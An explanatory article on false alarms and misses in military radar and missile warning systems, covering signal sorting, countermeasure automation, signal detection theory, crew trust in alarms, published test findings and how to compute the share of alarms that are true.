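# False alarms, the cry-wolf effect and reliance on automated threat warnings in combat aircraft

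## What radar and missile warning systems tell a crew

Combat aircraft carry two main kinds of threat warning equipment. A *radar warning receiver* detects radar signals reaching the aircraft, identifies their source and alerts the crew. A *missile warning system* detects an approaching missile, usually by its ultraviolet or infrared emission, and alerts the crew or triggers countermeasures such as flares.

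Radar and missile warning systems both produce *false alarms*, which are warnings given when no threat is present, and *misses*, which are threats that draw no warning. Crews adapt to the two errors differently, so a system's usefulness depends on their habits as well as on its electronics. Crews who have had many false alarms may respond to the next alarm late or not at all. Crews whose system has missed a real threat may start watching for threats themselves, which leaves less attention for flying or searching for targets.

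### Radar warning receivers

A radar finds an aircraft by sending out pulses and detecting their echoes. The signal weakens on the way out and again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. The pulse that reaches the aircraft has travelled only one way, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. A receiver on the aircraft can therefore usually detect a radar before the radar detects the aircraft.

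A radar warning receiver has to sort the pulses it picks up into a short list of named radars, which is harder than detecting them. The US Air Force Academy course text *Reading — Electromagnetic Support* treats this sorting and naming as the hard part of the device's engineering. Hundreds of radars may transmit in the same area, and a US Navy engineering handbook, reprinted online as RF Cafe's *Signal Sorting Methods and Direction Finding*, warns that a receiver open to all of them may face up to a million pulses a second.

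When a radar that guides surface-to-air missiles transmits at 10 gigahertz, its pulses reach four small antennas on the aircraft, one for each quarter around it. The radar warning receiver compares the signal's strength at each antenna to estimate the radar's direction roughly. It also records each pulse's frequency, width, power and time of arrival. After a second pulse, it can measure the *pulse repetition interval*, the time between one pulse and the next, which is the most useful single number for identifying a radar. The beam's sweep rate takes longest to measure because the receiver has to wait for the beam to come round again.

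The processor then separates this radar's pulses from all the others by grouping those that share a direction, a frequency and a width. RF Cafe's reprint of the handbook explains that direction is the best one to start with, because a radar can change its frequency and timing from one pulse to the next but not its location. USAFA's *Demo — RWR Scope*, a teaching simulation, shows on one timeline the pulses of an early-warning radar (one every 5 milliseconds), a target-acquisition radar (every 2 milliseconds) and a tracking radar (every 0.1 milliseconds). The combined timeline is almost unreadable, but once the software separates the pulses by frequency, each radar's pulses appear at regular intervals.

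The radar warning receiver then compares its measurements with a stored library of known radars, which intelligence units have compiled from recorded signals. If the measurements match an entry, the receiver identifies the radar. If nothing matches but the waveform resembles those that weapon systems use, the receiver shows the crew a symbol for an unknown emitter. Some modern fighter radars have nearly identical frequencies and pulse intervals, so a match can also be ambiguous, which is one of several causes of incorrect warnings.

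The receiver keeps measuring a radar's signal after identifying the radar. For example, if the interval between pulses drops from 1 millisecond to 0.1 while the direction holds steady and the power rises, the radar has stopped searching and begun to track the aircraft. If the receiver then also picks up a signal of the kind used to guide a missile in flight, it gives a launch warning. Because it infers the missile from the radar's behaviour, it can warn of a launch that hasn't happened or miss one that has.

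Crews receive a radar warning as a symbol and a sound. The AN/ALR-67(V)2, the US Navy's standard receiver for fighters in the 1990s, places a coded symbol on a display at the bearing of the radar and plays one of several tones, depending on whether the radar is new, belongs to an enemy fighter, or has changed what it is doing. A helicopter receiver of the same generation, the AN/APR-39A(V)2, used spoken warnings. Its predecessor played the radar pulses to the pilot as sound, and the pilot had to recognise the threat by its tone and judge its distance from the loudness. Newer receivers do this in software, so the crew gets the result instead of the pulses. *Navy's New Radar Warning Receiver Needs More Testing* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, states that such displays also rank the threats by danger, and that the pilot then chooses the response, such as jamming the radar.

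The symbol shows a bearing in the plane of the wings but not height, and receivers of this type cannot measure range. They also detect only radio transmissions, so they miss heat-seeking missiles, which emit none. A radar crew may keep its set switched off until the last moment, and some radars spread their energy too thinly for the receiver to register. USAFA teaches cadets to treat the sudden loss of a tracking radar's signal as a possible attack.

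### Missile warning systems

Of all threats, a radar warning receiver is least able to report the shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile. *Infrared Countermeasures Test and Evaluation* (Hinton, 2007), a short survey by a Pentagon test manager, describes one locking on to a large jet at 3,000 feet, accelerating to twice the speed of sound and arriving in less than five seconds. A missile warning system has to do its work within that time and leave enough for the countermeasure to take effect.

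The system detects the hot exhaust plume of a missile's rocket motor. According to EMSOPEDIA's *Missile Warning System*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of electronic warfare, each sensor covers a cone of about 100 degrees, so four cover the full circle around the aircraft and one or two more cover the areas above and below. A processing unit picks out possible missiles from the stream of images and tracks them. It may correct for the aircraft's own movement so that a fixed light on the ground does not look like something in flight. When a track resembles a missile closely enough, the unit raises the alarm and passes the missile's direction to the countermeasures. DOT&E's *Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasures / Common Missile Warning System (ATIRCM/CMWS)*, a 2007 report from the Pentagon's operational test office, describes the US Army's version, which warned the pilots and triggered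 flares automatically. About 760 Army aircraft carried it at the time.

The choice of waveband has a large effect on errors. Ozone absorbs the sun's radiation in part of the ultraviolet, so a sensor working there detects a missile's plume against an almost black background. Its range is only about 3 to 5 kilometres, roughly the same as the missile's, and a missile at twice the speed of sound covers 3 kilometres in four or five seconds. Infrared sensors detect a plume from much further away, which gives the crew more time, but they must pick it out of a cluttered scene. EMSOPEDIA attributes the slow entry of infrared warners into service to the resulting false alarms. An aircraft can carry both types, and DOT&E has described a test of a CH-47F Chinook helicopter fitted with an infrared warner alongside the Army's ultraviolet one.

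### Who releases the countermeasures

An alarm can lead to the release of flares in several ways, which differ in how much they leave to the crew. The AN/ALE-47, a common flare dispenser, offers most of them. Symetrics' *AN/ALE-47 CMDS*, a manufacturer's brochure, divides the job into three steps: a person or machine must judge the threat, select the type, number and timing of the decoys, and consent to their release.

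- In manual operation the crew does all three, using programmes loaded beforehand.
- In semi-automatic operation the dispenser's computer analyses the threat and selects the response, and the crew only consents.
- In fully automatic operation the computer does everything, including the consent.

A further setting, bypass, lets the crew fire decoys even if the computer has failed.

The labels are less dependable than this list suggests. In the US Army's manual for the CH-47, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, the same dispenser has a position marked SEMI that releases flares without any crew action once the missile detector reports a threat. The manual describes the automatic position in exactly the same words. The label "semi-automatic" in a comparison of aircraft or a report of a trial therefore doesn't establish whether a person had to agree before the flares were released.

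The best route depends on how far the warnings can be trusted. BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, a sales page, recommends automatic response as the most protective. That is plausible when a missile is five seconds away, because the crew may not have time to give consent. But automatic release also uses up flares on every false alarm, and the crew has no chance to stop it. The crew's remaining option is cruder, and on the CH-47 it is a switch that shuts off the missile detector's input to the dispenser, which a crew that has lost patience with false alarms can use.

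### The four outcomes, the threshold and sensitivity

At any moment a threat is either present or absent, and the system either warns or stays silent. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Threat present | No threat present |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Silence** | Miss | Correct silence |

A warning set off by a friendly radar is a false alarm, since nothing endangers the aircraft. But because it has a real source, it is called a *nuisance alarm* to distinguish it from warnings caused by noise or faulty software.

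How often each outcome occurs depends on two properties of the system that are easy to confuse. The *threshold* is the amount of evidence that the system requires before it sounds an alarm: how closely the pulses must match a library entry, or how much a moving point of light must resemble a missile. *Sensitivity* is how well the system separates threats from everything else, whatever the threshold. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such decisions, measures sensitivity by a quantity written d′ ("d prime"). Let *H* be the share of threats that draw a warning and *F* the share of harmless events that do. Then

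d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. A system that warns equally often whether or not a threat is present has a d′ of zero.

A designer can change the alert threshold in software. Threats and harmless events can produce similar evidence, so a lower threshold triggers more alarms for both. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), tested two thresholds in a simulated alert that warned student pilots of conflicts with other air traffic. At the higher threshold, the alert detected 36 of 46 real conflicts and sounded for 10 of 34 harmless passes. At the lower one, it detected 42 of the 46 and sounded for 16 of the 34. Lowering the threshold therefore led to six fewer misses and six more false alarms, leaving the total at 20 errors. Sensitivity (d′)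 hardly changed, from about 1.3 to 1.4. The equal trade-off reflects the experiment's mix of events, more than half of which were real conflicts. Where threats are rare, avoiding each miss can add many false alarms, and a given alarm is then much less likely to be true.

Reducing missed detections and false alarms at the same time takes better evidence. USAFA's *Demo — ROC Explorer* plots detections against false alarms and shows that changing the threshold only moves the system along a fixed curve, while a stronger signal moves it to a better one. USAFA's *Reading — Detection Theory* says that an ordinary radar looking at a steady target needs a signal 13 decibels above the noise, or about 20 times its power, to achieve 90 per cent detection with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. If the echo fluctuates, the figure rises to around 21 decibels, more than 100 times the noise power.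 One way to meet these requirements is to add up many pulses, which means looking for longer. A missile warning system can also benefit from a longer look, but it has only seconds in which to take one.

### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

A warning protects the aircraft only if it leads to the right action, and silence is useful only if it lets the crew get on with something else. Researchers call acting on a warning "compliance" and treating silence as a sign of safety "reliance". *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) takes this distinction from earlier work by Meyer.

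*Compliance* means acting as an alarm directs when it sounds. For example, a pilot who hears a warning of a missile from the left turns hard and releases flares without first looking for a smoke trail. *Reliance* means acting as if there is no threat while the system is silent. A helicopter crew relies on the system when it crosses a valley with no tone in the headset and both pilots watch the route and the landing site instead of scanning the hillsides for launches. The *concurrent task* is the other work a crew does while the warning system is in use, such as watching the route and the landing site.

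Compliance and reliance can both be mistakes. A crew that turns hard for a false alarm has complied, and a crew that ignores the hillsides because the system is silent has relied on it, even if a missile is on its way. A turn after an alarm is not always compliance, since the pilot may have seen the missile anyway. To account for this, Wiczorek and colleagues first measure how readily people report a threat without a warning system, then count only the change in that readiness when a cue appears.

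The *cry-wolf effect* is a loss of compliance in which people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after experiencing false ones. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, describe ignoring alarms altogether as its extreme form. Delay is more common. A pilot who has come to doubt the system may make a *cross-check*, looking outside or at another display to see whether the alarm is true before acting on it. This is good practice in much of aviation, but when a shoulder-fired missile is approaching, it may take up all the time available to respond.

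Misses reduce a crew's reliance on the system's silence. If the system has a record of missing threats, the crew has reason to keep looking for them itself, and its concurrent task suffers. On the simplest account, a *false-alarm-prone* system (one whose errors are mostly false alarms) weakens the crew's response to alarms, while a *miss-prone* system weakens its reliance on silence. In experiments, however, false alarms sometimes appear to weaken both.

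Wickens and Colcombe observe that designers usually set the threshold low because they consider a miss the more serious error. This makes sense for the equipment alone, since a miss can lose the aircraft, while a false alarm uses some flares and a moment's attention. But it assumes that the crew will respond to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first. Wickens and Colcombe cite earlier work by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person and an alarm together may do better than the person alone only when false alarms are fairly infrequent. If a lower threshold catches one more missile in ten, but the extra false alarms lead crews to ignore or second-guess two true warnings in ten, the aircraft is worse off. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to consider how crews will react to errors when deciding which ones to tolerate.

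## Measuring how often a warning system is wrong

Choosing a threshold means trading misses against false alarms, and doing that sensibly requires knowing how many of each a system produces. These numbers are hard to get, partly because "false alarm" covers several faults with different causes and fixes. Most military test results are also secret, and even a tester who can see all of them may have only a few hundred flight hours of data.

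### Kinds of error

A nuisance alarm, such as one set off by a friendly radar, sounds the same to the crew as an alarm caused by electronic noise or a software fault, so the distinction matters mainly to the engineer. Raising the threshold removes many alarms caused by noise but far fewer caused by friendly radars, whose signals may be as strong and clean as hostile ones. To reduce those, the engineer needs a better way to tell the two apart.

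In a wrong identification, the system warns of something real but gives it the wrong name. If one missile radar appears under the name of another, a tester who counts only hits and misses will record a hit, even though the crew may choose the wrong jamming or the wrong turn as a result. A hostile radar that appears as friendly is a miss in practice, and a friendly radar that appears as hostile is a nuisance alarm. To catch these cases, testers have to record which symbol, if any, appeared for each radar on the range.

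The last kind of error is the built-in test false alarm. Warning systems check their own circuits and software with a *built-in test*, which reports faults to the crew and the mechanics. A false alarm occurs when the test reports a fault in equipment that is working. These errors should be counted separately from false threat warnings, but they can do similar harm, because a crew that believes its receiver has failed has little reason to act on its alarms or to trust that no alarm means no threat.

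### Why radar warning receivers err

A radar warning receiver identifies radars by their pulses, so it can have difficulty telling apart radars with similar signals. *Navy TACAIR Radar Warning Receiver* (Sticht, Mulham and Johnson, 1997) describes how the fighter radars of the time made this harder by changing their signals during operation. To measure the range to one target while searching for others, such a radar may change its pulse interval, interleave several intervals or switch frequency. It can therefore switch from a mode unique to its type to one that other types also use. The receiver then has to keep its earlier identification, because the new pulses alone aren't enough to identify the radar.

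One remedy was to store narrower ranges of pulse interval in the library, which the Navy specialists called "sliver" intervals. A narrower range excludes more radars with similar timing, but it presumably also excludes the right radar more often, if that radar's timing differs slightly from the intelligence record. The Navy's next receiver, the ALR-67(V)3, measured the frequency and width of every pulse precisely, which gave the processor more to compare.

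Extra measurements take time, however. Borden (1998), in *Human Intuition and Decision-Making Systems*, describes a design tool for reprogramming radar warning receivers that accounts for how many seconds each measurement takes. At each step the tool selects the measurement that removes the most uncertainty per second, and it keeps adding steps until each path ends in an answer or in "Unknown". Some errors therefore occur because the receiver has to answer by a deadline, and with another second of listening it might have distinguished two radars that it confused.

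No such procedure can do better than its database, as Borden also points out. The library of known radars always has gaps, because an enemy may hold back certain modes for wartime or intelligence units may never have recorded a new radar. The library also has to suit the region where the aircraft flies. An Air Force squadron writes the library, called a *mission data file*, for the F-15's newest warning and jamming system, the Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS). According to *Crows drive EPAWSS readiness in USAFE*, a military news release from DVIDS, the squadron went through several versions to get the best performance within one specified area of operations. A file tuned for one region may do worse in another.

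How long a gap lasts then depends on how quickly the squadron can rewrite the file. DOT&E's *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)*, the test office's public account of the system's 2023–24 trials, reports that the software for assembling these files was hard to use and too slow for the Air Force's updated requirements. The squadron had reported 20 deficiencies in it.

Many of the radar signals around a combat aircraft come from friendly or neutral sources, such as wingmen, allies, warships and fishing boats. The fighter's own radar is another powerful transmitter, on the same airframe as the warning antennas. The F/A-18 display for the ALR-67(V)3 had separate symbols for hostile, ambiguous, friendly and unknown emitters, so it could mark an identification as doubtful.

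A warning receiver can measure signals correctly and still show the crew a wrong picture. When the Air Force flew its ALR-69A receiver on C-130 transports in 2008, the crews could only partly use the display. DOT&E's *ALR-69A Radar Warning Receiver (RWR)* lists the reasons: some threats were misidentified, and the processor sometimes split one threat into two symbols or failed to connect signals that belonged together. Symbols also had the wrong "age-out" time, which is how long a symbol stays on the screen after the signal stops. With the wrong setting, the crew may see a warning for a radar that has gone off the air or lose the symbol for one that may still be there. These faults have little to do with how well the antennas pick up a signal.

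### Why missile warning systems err

A missile warning system looks for a bright spot against a background, with no pulse pattern to match, so it can mistake other bright sources for a missile. The AN/AAR-47, which the US services fitted to many of their transports and helicopters, had enough trouble with bright lights that the Navy and the Air Force each developed a fix. The Navy added a second detector to each sensor. The Air Force used "smart cables" to limit the sensors' exposure to such light, and later switched to the Navy's version. DOT&E's 2006 report *AN/AAR-47 A(V)2 Upgrade Missile / Laser Warning Receiver* concluded that, on a KC-130J tanker, the extra detector reduced the system's sensitivity to bright lights.

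The same tests also showed that all versions of the AAR-47 may become significantly worse at detecting threats in certain environments. DOT&E attributed this to the age of the sensor design and ruled out the way any particular aircraft carried it. The environments are secret, but DOT&E urged the services to make sure that crews knew about them. Crews can hear a false alarm, but unless they have been told beforehand, they cannot tell that entering a different environment has made their system more likely to miss threats.

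A single error rate therefore gives a buyer little information. The buyer needs the system's *error profile*, meaning the kinds of error it makes, how often it makes them, and in what circumstances.

Infrared warning systems pick up more background radiation than ultraviolet ones. The Army's Limited Interim Missile Warning System, an infrared replacement for the ultraviolet Common Missile Warning System, uses two-colour sensors, which view the scene in two infrared bands. Comparing the bands helps distinguish a rocket plume from sunlit ground, because the two divide their energy between the bands differently. The newer systems also report gunfire and, in some cases, lasers, which is useful to helicopter crews but gives the systems more ways to misidentify a real event.

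### What the tests found

The fullest public list of a receiver's errors is 30 years old. In 1996 GAO examined the Navy's records of cases in which ALR-67(V)3 prototypes had failed to perform as expected. The auditors found that the receiver had:

- misidentified threat radars, or identified friendly radars as threats;
- warned of several threats when there was one, or of one when there were several;
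- failed to detect radars that were tracking the aircraft;
- warned of threats that did not exist because the F/A-18's own radar was operating normally.

The list includes both false alarms and misses by the same equipment, so changing the threshold alone could not have fixed both problems. The prototypes needed better sensitivity, in the statistical sense of telling threats from non-threats, and better integration with the aircraft.

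GAO published no counts, so readers can't tell from its list whether a given fault appeared on every flight or once in the whole programme. GAO did show that the faults were persistent. The Navy had known of some since mid-1993, and the contractor itself advised correcting many of them before operational evaluation. The Navy still planned to order the first production sets after a test phase held mostly in an indoor chamber, and before four months of flights over the range at China Lake, California.

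GAO objected because the Navy had started producing two earlier versions of the ALR-67 before operational tests. Some pilots distrusted the original receiver enough to stop using it in the 1991 Gulf War. With the next version, the Navy had to put some 230 sets, worth $75 million, into storage until it could modify them.

These faults were in prototypes and don't describe the radar warning receiver that later entered service, which the Super Hornet still uses. Shepherd (2025) reported in *Raytheon completes review of new F/A-18 electronic warfare prototype* that the Navy would begin testing a replacement in fiscal 2026.

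The Army's test of its Common Missile Warning System at Concord, New Hampshire, in November 2003 was well designed to measure both false alarms and missed detections. Testers exposed the system to simulated missile plumes and to known sources of false alarms, and learned which of those sources could trigger it and how well it detected plumes at various launch ranges. DOT&E's *Suite of Integrated Infrared Countermeasures (SIIRCM)*, the public account, names none of the sources and gives no rates. It does show how quickly such results can go out of date, since a false-alarm rate applies only to the software version tested. A live-fire trial of a major software upgrade uncovered what DOT&E called "a serious operational problem", the developers changed the software again, and firings in July 2004 went better.

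In the month of the Concord test, after helicopter losses in the Middle East, the Secretary of the Army ordered modern infrared countermeasures for the fleet as soon as possible. The authorised purchase rose to 200 warning systems, and the Army was to buy most of them before the system's main operational test in 2005.

Haste also affected the evaluation of the interim successor, which the Army finished testing in the spring of 2022 after cutting back the planned trials to save time. According to DOT&E's *Limited Interim Missile Warning System (LIMWS)*, laboratory runs, flights in realistic surroundings and live missile firings gave testers enough data to assess the false-alarm rate. DOT&E concluded that the system was effective enough to support operations, but the rate itself is in a classified report from May 2022. The public assessment of reliability, a separate question, was favourable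 but tentative because the helicopters had flown too few hours to give much confidence.

EPAWSS is the easiest case to misread, because the false alarms in its public record are reports of equipment faults rather than threats. DOT&E's 2022 entry, *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning and Survivability System (EPAWSS)*, recorded a "very high incidence" of built-in test failure indications and warned that crews might lose confidence in the system or might not know when a real failure occurred. A year later, DOT&E was still concerned about fault indications caused by software, although anomalies that required the crew to step in were becoming less frequent. In the operational test that ended in January 2024, the built-in test performed better but still gave false alarms.

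*F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, refers to "a significant number" of these alarms. The official text gives no figure and doesn't use the word "significant", and neither account gives the rate at which EPAWSS warned of a radar that wasn't there. DOT&E found that the radar warning function needed improvement but didn't say publicly what was wrong with it. The Air Force cleared the system for full production in early 2025. *South Korean F-15K Slam Eagle Will Get EPAWSS Electronic Warfare System* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that South Korea's F-15s will carry it too.

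### The most recent reports

The reports of the past two years describe more testing than earlier ones but give no more error rates. For example, DOT&E's *AN/APR-39E(V)2 Modernized Radar Warning Receiver (MRWR)* describes three developmental tests in 2023 of the Army's new radar warning receiver for helicopters. In the first, engineers put an Apache helicopter in a shielded chamber and illuminated it with threat and background signals together. In the second, a laboratory demonstration of the built-in test, they ran 194 cases, and the receiver met the Army's requirements for detecting and locating faults.

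Meeting those requirements shows that the built-in test finds real faults, but not how often it will report nonexistent ones in flight, where EPAWSS had its trouble and where vibration, heat and interacting software are factors.

For the third test, the Army flew an Apache against the radars on the China Lake range and then through the Los Angeles area. The city has a dense mixture of signals but no hostile radars, so every threat warning there would have been a false alarm or a nuisance alarm. Flying over a city is a cheap way to test the system against many harmless signals in a short time. The public account omits the number of warnings the crew received.

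Operational testing of the same receiver began in November 2024. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) states that the Army had completed all but one of the tests by the end of fiscal 2025. DOT&E planned to report on the tests during fiscal 2026, before the Army decided on full production.

Missile warning systems have gone through a similar series of trials. DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures (CCM)* describes a Pentagon unit that takes missile simulators and other portable instruments to test sites. In 2024 the unit supported a four-phase test in which MH-60M helicopters flew in four geographic regions with the interim warning system and another sensor, which cued a laser jammer. Testing in different regions makes sense when the background causes many of the errors. Again, the paper gives no false-alarm rates.

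Secrecy is justified here because an enemy who knew which lights trigger false alarms in a warner, or where it cannot detect threats, could exploit both. Outsiders can therefore learn the kinds of error but hardly ever how often they occur. A buyer inside government can ask for the classified figures, but error rates measured on a test range are probably too low, because a range has fewer signals than combat and so fewer chances to confuse one radar with another. DOT&E has acknowledged that the Pentagon's ranges cannot represent a modern threat environment with realistic signal density, a shortfall that affects every assessment of electronic warfare equipment. It judged the performance of EPAWSS in modern combat environments to be unknown.

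### Errors per hour and errors per opportunity

A tester can express false alarms as a rate per flight hour or as a share of the occasions on which one could have occurred. The second is the *F* in the formula for d′, the share of harmless events that draw a warning. A simple equation connects them:

false alarms per hour = harmless events per hour × *F*.

Suppose a missile warning system gives a false alarm for one in every thousand bright objects it examines. Over empty country it examines two objects an hour and gives a false alarm about once every 500 hours. Over a city it examines 200 an hour and gives one about every five hours. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real effect. The crew over the city will think the system is a hundred times worse, although the equipment and its threshold are identical.

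The hourly rate describes how often a crew will face false alarms and how many flares an automatic dispenser will waste. At one false alarm in ten hours, a crew has roughly an 18 per cent chance of at least one on a two-hour flight. The rate per opportunity is better for comparing two sensors because it depends less on where each was flown. If a contract demands "no more than one false alarm in 50 hours" without naming the surroundings, the supplier has an incentive to test over desert, where there is less to trigger false alarms.

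A warning system can miss a missile only when someone fires one, so the number of misses per peacetime flight hour is close to zero both for an excellent system and for one with its sensors disconnected. Peacetime flying can show how often a system gives false alarms, but not how well it detects threats. To measure detection, testers must present real or simulated threats and count the share that triggers a warning.

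The rate per opportunity is also difficult to measure, because the tester must decide what counts as an opportunity. For a radar warning receiver, it might be each harmless radar within range. A missile warner watches continuously, so the tester could count every bright object, every minute or every second. Suppose a system detects 90 per cent of missiles and gives one false alarm in ten hours. If it examines 100 harmless objects an hour, *F* is one in 1,000 and d′ is about 4.4. If the tester counts each second as an opportunity instead, *F* falls to one in 36,000 and d′ rises to about 5.3, although the system has not improved. Two values of d′ are therefore comparable only if the testers counted opportunities in the same way.

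### What a small test can support

A warning system that flies for 300 hours without a false alarm may still be capable of giving one, because a system with a modest false-alarm rate will sometimes go that long without one by chance. An analyst can calculate how high the true rate could be before such a result becomes implausible.

If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of none in 300 hours is e^(−300*r*). Testers usually ask for 95 per cent confidence, so they look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

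e^(−300*r*) = 0.05, which gives *r* = 3.0 / 300, or about 1 in 100 hours.

At any higher rate, 300 hours without a false alarm would happen less than one time in twenty. The test therefore supports only the claim that the system gives fewer than about one false alarm in 100 hours. The 3.0 in the calculation is the same for any test without false alarms, so a tester can find the upper limit on the false alarm rate by dividing three by the number of hours.

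Similarly, if the system detects each missile with probability *p*, the chance that it detects all 20 missiles in 20 trials is *p*^20. Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.86, so a perfect score in 20 trials supports only a detection rate above about 86 per cent. A system that misses one missile in ten would still detect all 20 about one time in eight. The table gives the same calculation for other results.

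| Test result | What it supports at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| No false alarm in 300 hours | Fewer than 1 in about 100 hours |
| One false alarm in 300 hours | Fewer than 1 in about 63 hours |
| No false alarm in 3,000 hours | Fewer than 1 in about 1,000 hours |
| 5 detections in 5 trials | Detection rate above 55 per cent |
| 19 detections in 20 trials | Detection rate above 78 per cent |
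| 20 detections in 20 trials | Detection rate above 86 per cent |
| 59 detections in 59 trials | Detection rate above 95 per cent |

If a tester spreads 20 trials evenly over four kinds of terrain, the row for five trials applies to each. Even with a perfect score over all 20, the system might detect little more than half of the missiles in one kind of terrain. An average can hide a fault like the AAR-47's weakness in certain environments.

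Small samples also make it hard to show that an upgrade has worked. Suppose the old software detects 18 of 20 simulated missiles and the new software detects all 20. If the two versions were equally good and two misses occurred in the 40 trials, both misses would come from the old version about one time in four, so the result is weak evidence of improvement.

The calculation for false alarms assumes that they occur independently, but they often don't. One industrial site beside a flight path may set off a warning system ten times in an afternoon and then not at all for a month. Three hundred hours of flying around a single airfield therefore provide far less information than 300 hours over varied terrain. The true uncertainty is larger than the table shows, and flying more hours over the same ground will not correct this.

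Planning can recover some of the loss. In its 2025 annual report, DOT&E defends *design of experiments*, a set of statistical methods for choosing which conditions to test together and for combining data from separate events. The tester varies distance, background and missile type in a planned pattern, so that each trial provides information about all three, rather than running 20 trials at one distance and then 20 against one background. This gets more information from a small budget, but it depends on the test team flying the pattern as planned. The Army gave up some of the planned coverage when it cut back its trials of the interim missile warning system.

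These calculations assume that the simulated missile looks like a real one to the sensor. In 2004 the Navy tested the AAR-47 on the KC-130J and had to repeat the test because poor procedures with the ground-based missile simulators had made the first one inadequate. In 2006 the Navy still had no formal standard for the simulators. Computer models of missile plumes are based on a limited number of static firings and live shots at low angles, so they are least reliable for a missile at a high angle of elevation. The Center for Countermeasures tried to collect the missing measurements with a balloon-borne system in Utah in 2024, but found that the balloon was unsuitable.

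## Calculating how far an alarm or a silence can be believed

A test on a range can show what share of missiles a warning system detects, but a pilot who hears an alarm needs to know the chance that it is true. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, calls these the developer's view and the operator's view. A system can be excellent by the first measure and poor by the second, yet defence documents sometimes use the terms for the two measures interchangeably.

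### The two predictive values

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of silences during which there is indeed no threat. Both follow from the four outcomes:

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms)

NPV = correct silences / (correct silences + misses)

Cazares illustrates positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV) with an imaginary cargo scanner. It examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain explosives. It sounds for 90 of those 100 and for 500 of the 10,000 harmless items, so it detects 90 per cent of threats and has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Only 90 of its 590 alarms are true, so its PPV is 15 per cent. Of the 9,510 items that draw no alarm, 9,500 are harmless, so its NPV is 99.9 per cent.

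The detection rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* each describe one kind of event, threats or harmless things. The PPV mixes the two kinds, so it also depends on how many there are of each. Let *b* be the *base rate*, the share of all events that are threats. Out of *N* events, *bN* are threats and produce *bHN* hits, while the remaining (1 − *b*)*N* produce (1 − *b*)*FN* false alarms. *N* cancels, which leaves

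PPV = *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

The same steps for silences give

NPV = (1 − *b*)(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *b*)(1 − *F*) + *b*(1 − *H*)).

These are forms of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The first is simple enough for mental arithmetic when expressed in odds, because the odds of a threat after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by *H*/*F*. For the scanner, *H*/*F* is 18, so an alarm changes odds of 1 to 100 into 18 to 100, which is the same 15 per cent probability.

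### Why rare threats make most alarms false

The equipment and its threshold determine the multiplier *H*/*F*, but the odds before the alarm depend on the enemy. If one cargo item in eleven held a bomb, 64 per cent of the same scanner's alarms would be true. If one in 10,000 did, about 0.2 per cent of the alarms would be true.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold often has a low PPV, because the danger it is meant to detect is usually very rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) reached the same conclusion about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Imminent collisions are so rare that few of the alarms precede a real one, even when the system detects most collisions and seldom gives a false alarm.

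*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes an extreme case. The US Federal Aviation Administration once considered a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that would find 95 per cent of bombs and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless bags. By one estimate, in normal use it would raise 5 million false alarms for every true one, which implies about one bomb in 100 million bags. The figures for cockpit warnings were less extreme, but officials were asking whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 was true. Buyers of such systems nevertheless commonly specified a high detection rate and no limit on false alarms.

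A higher base rate makes alarms more reliable but silences less reliable. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, varied only the base rate in a simulated factory task. As the base rate increased, the PPV rose from 10 to 90 per cent and the NPV fell from 98 to 41 per cent, so at the highest base rate most silences were wrong.

Manzey and colleagues also point out that operators can form an impression of the PPV and NPV from experience, but not of *H* and *F*. A crew learns how many of its alarms were false, but never how many harmless lights the sensor examined and correctly dismissed.

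### An example in flight hours

The figures in this example are invented, because the real ones are mostly secret. Suppose a fleet of helicopters flies 10,000 hours and meets 20 missile launches. Its warning system detects 95 per cent of the launches and gives a false alarm every 10 hours. The crews hear 19 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so the PPV is 19/1,019, or about 2 per cent.

| Conditions | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
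|---|---|---|---|
| 20 launches in 10,000 hours, a false alarm every 10 hours | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 20 launches in 10,000 hours, a false alarm every 100 hours | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 20 launches in 200 hours, a false alarm every 10 hours | 19 | 20 | 49% |

Better detection would hardly help, because the PPV would still be 2 per cent if the system caught all 20 missiles. A tenfold cut in false alarms, which would be very hard to achieve, would raise the PPV to 16 per cent. For half of the alarms to be true, engineers would have to cut false alarms to 19 in 10,000 hours, or about one every 526 hours. By the rule of three from the previous section, a test would need nearly 1,600 hours without a false alarm to support a claim of that rate.

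The third row has the original equipment, with the same 20 launches packed into 200 hours, and about half its alarms are true. This row and the 2 per cent average can describe the same campaign. If all 20 launches happened during 200 hours over one defended valley, all 980 alarms in the other 9,800 hours were false. The average would then be far too low over the valley and too high elsewhere. A crew would learn more about whether its next alarm is true from knowing whether it is flying over defended ground than from the tenfold improvement in the equipment.

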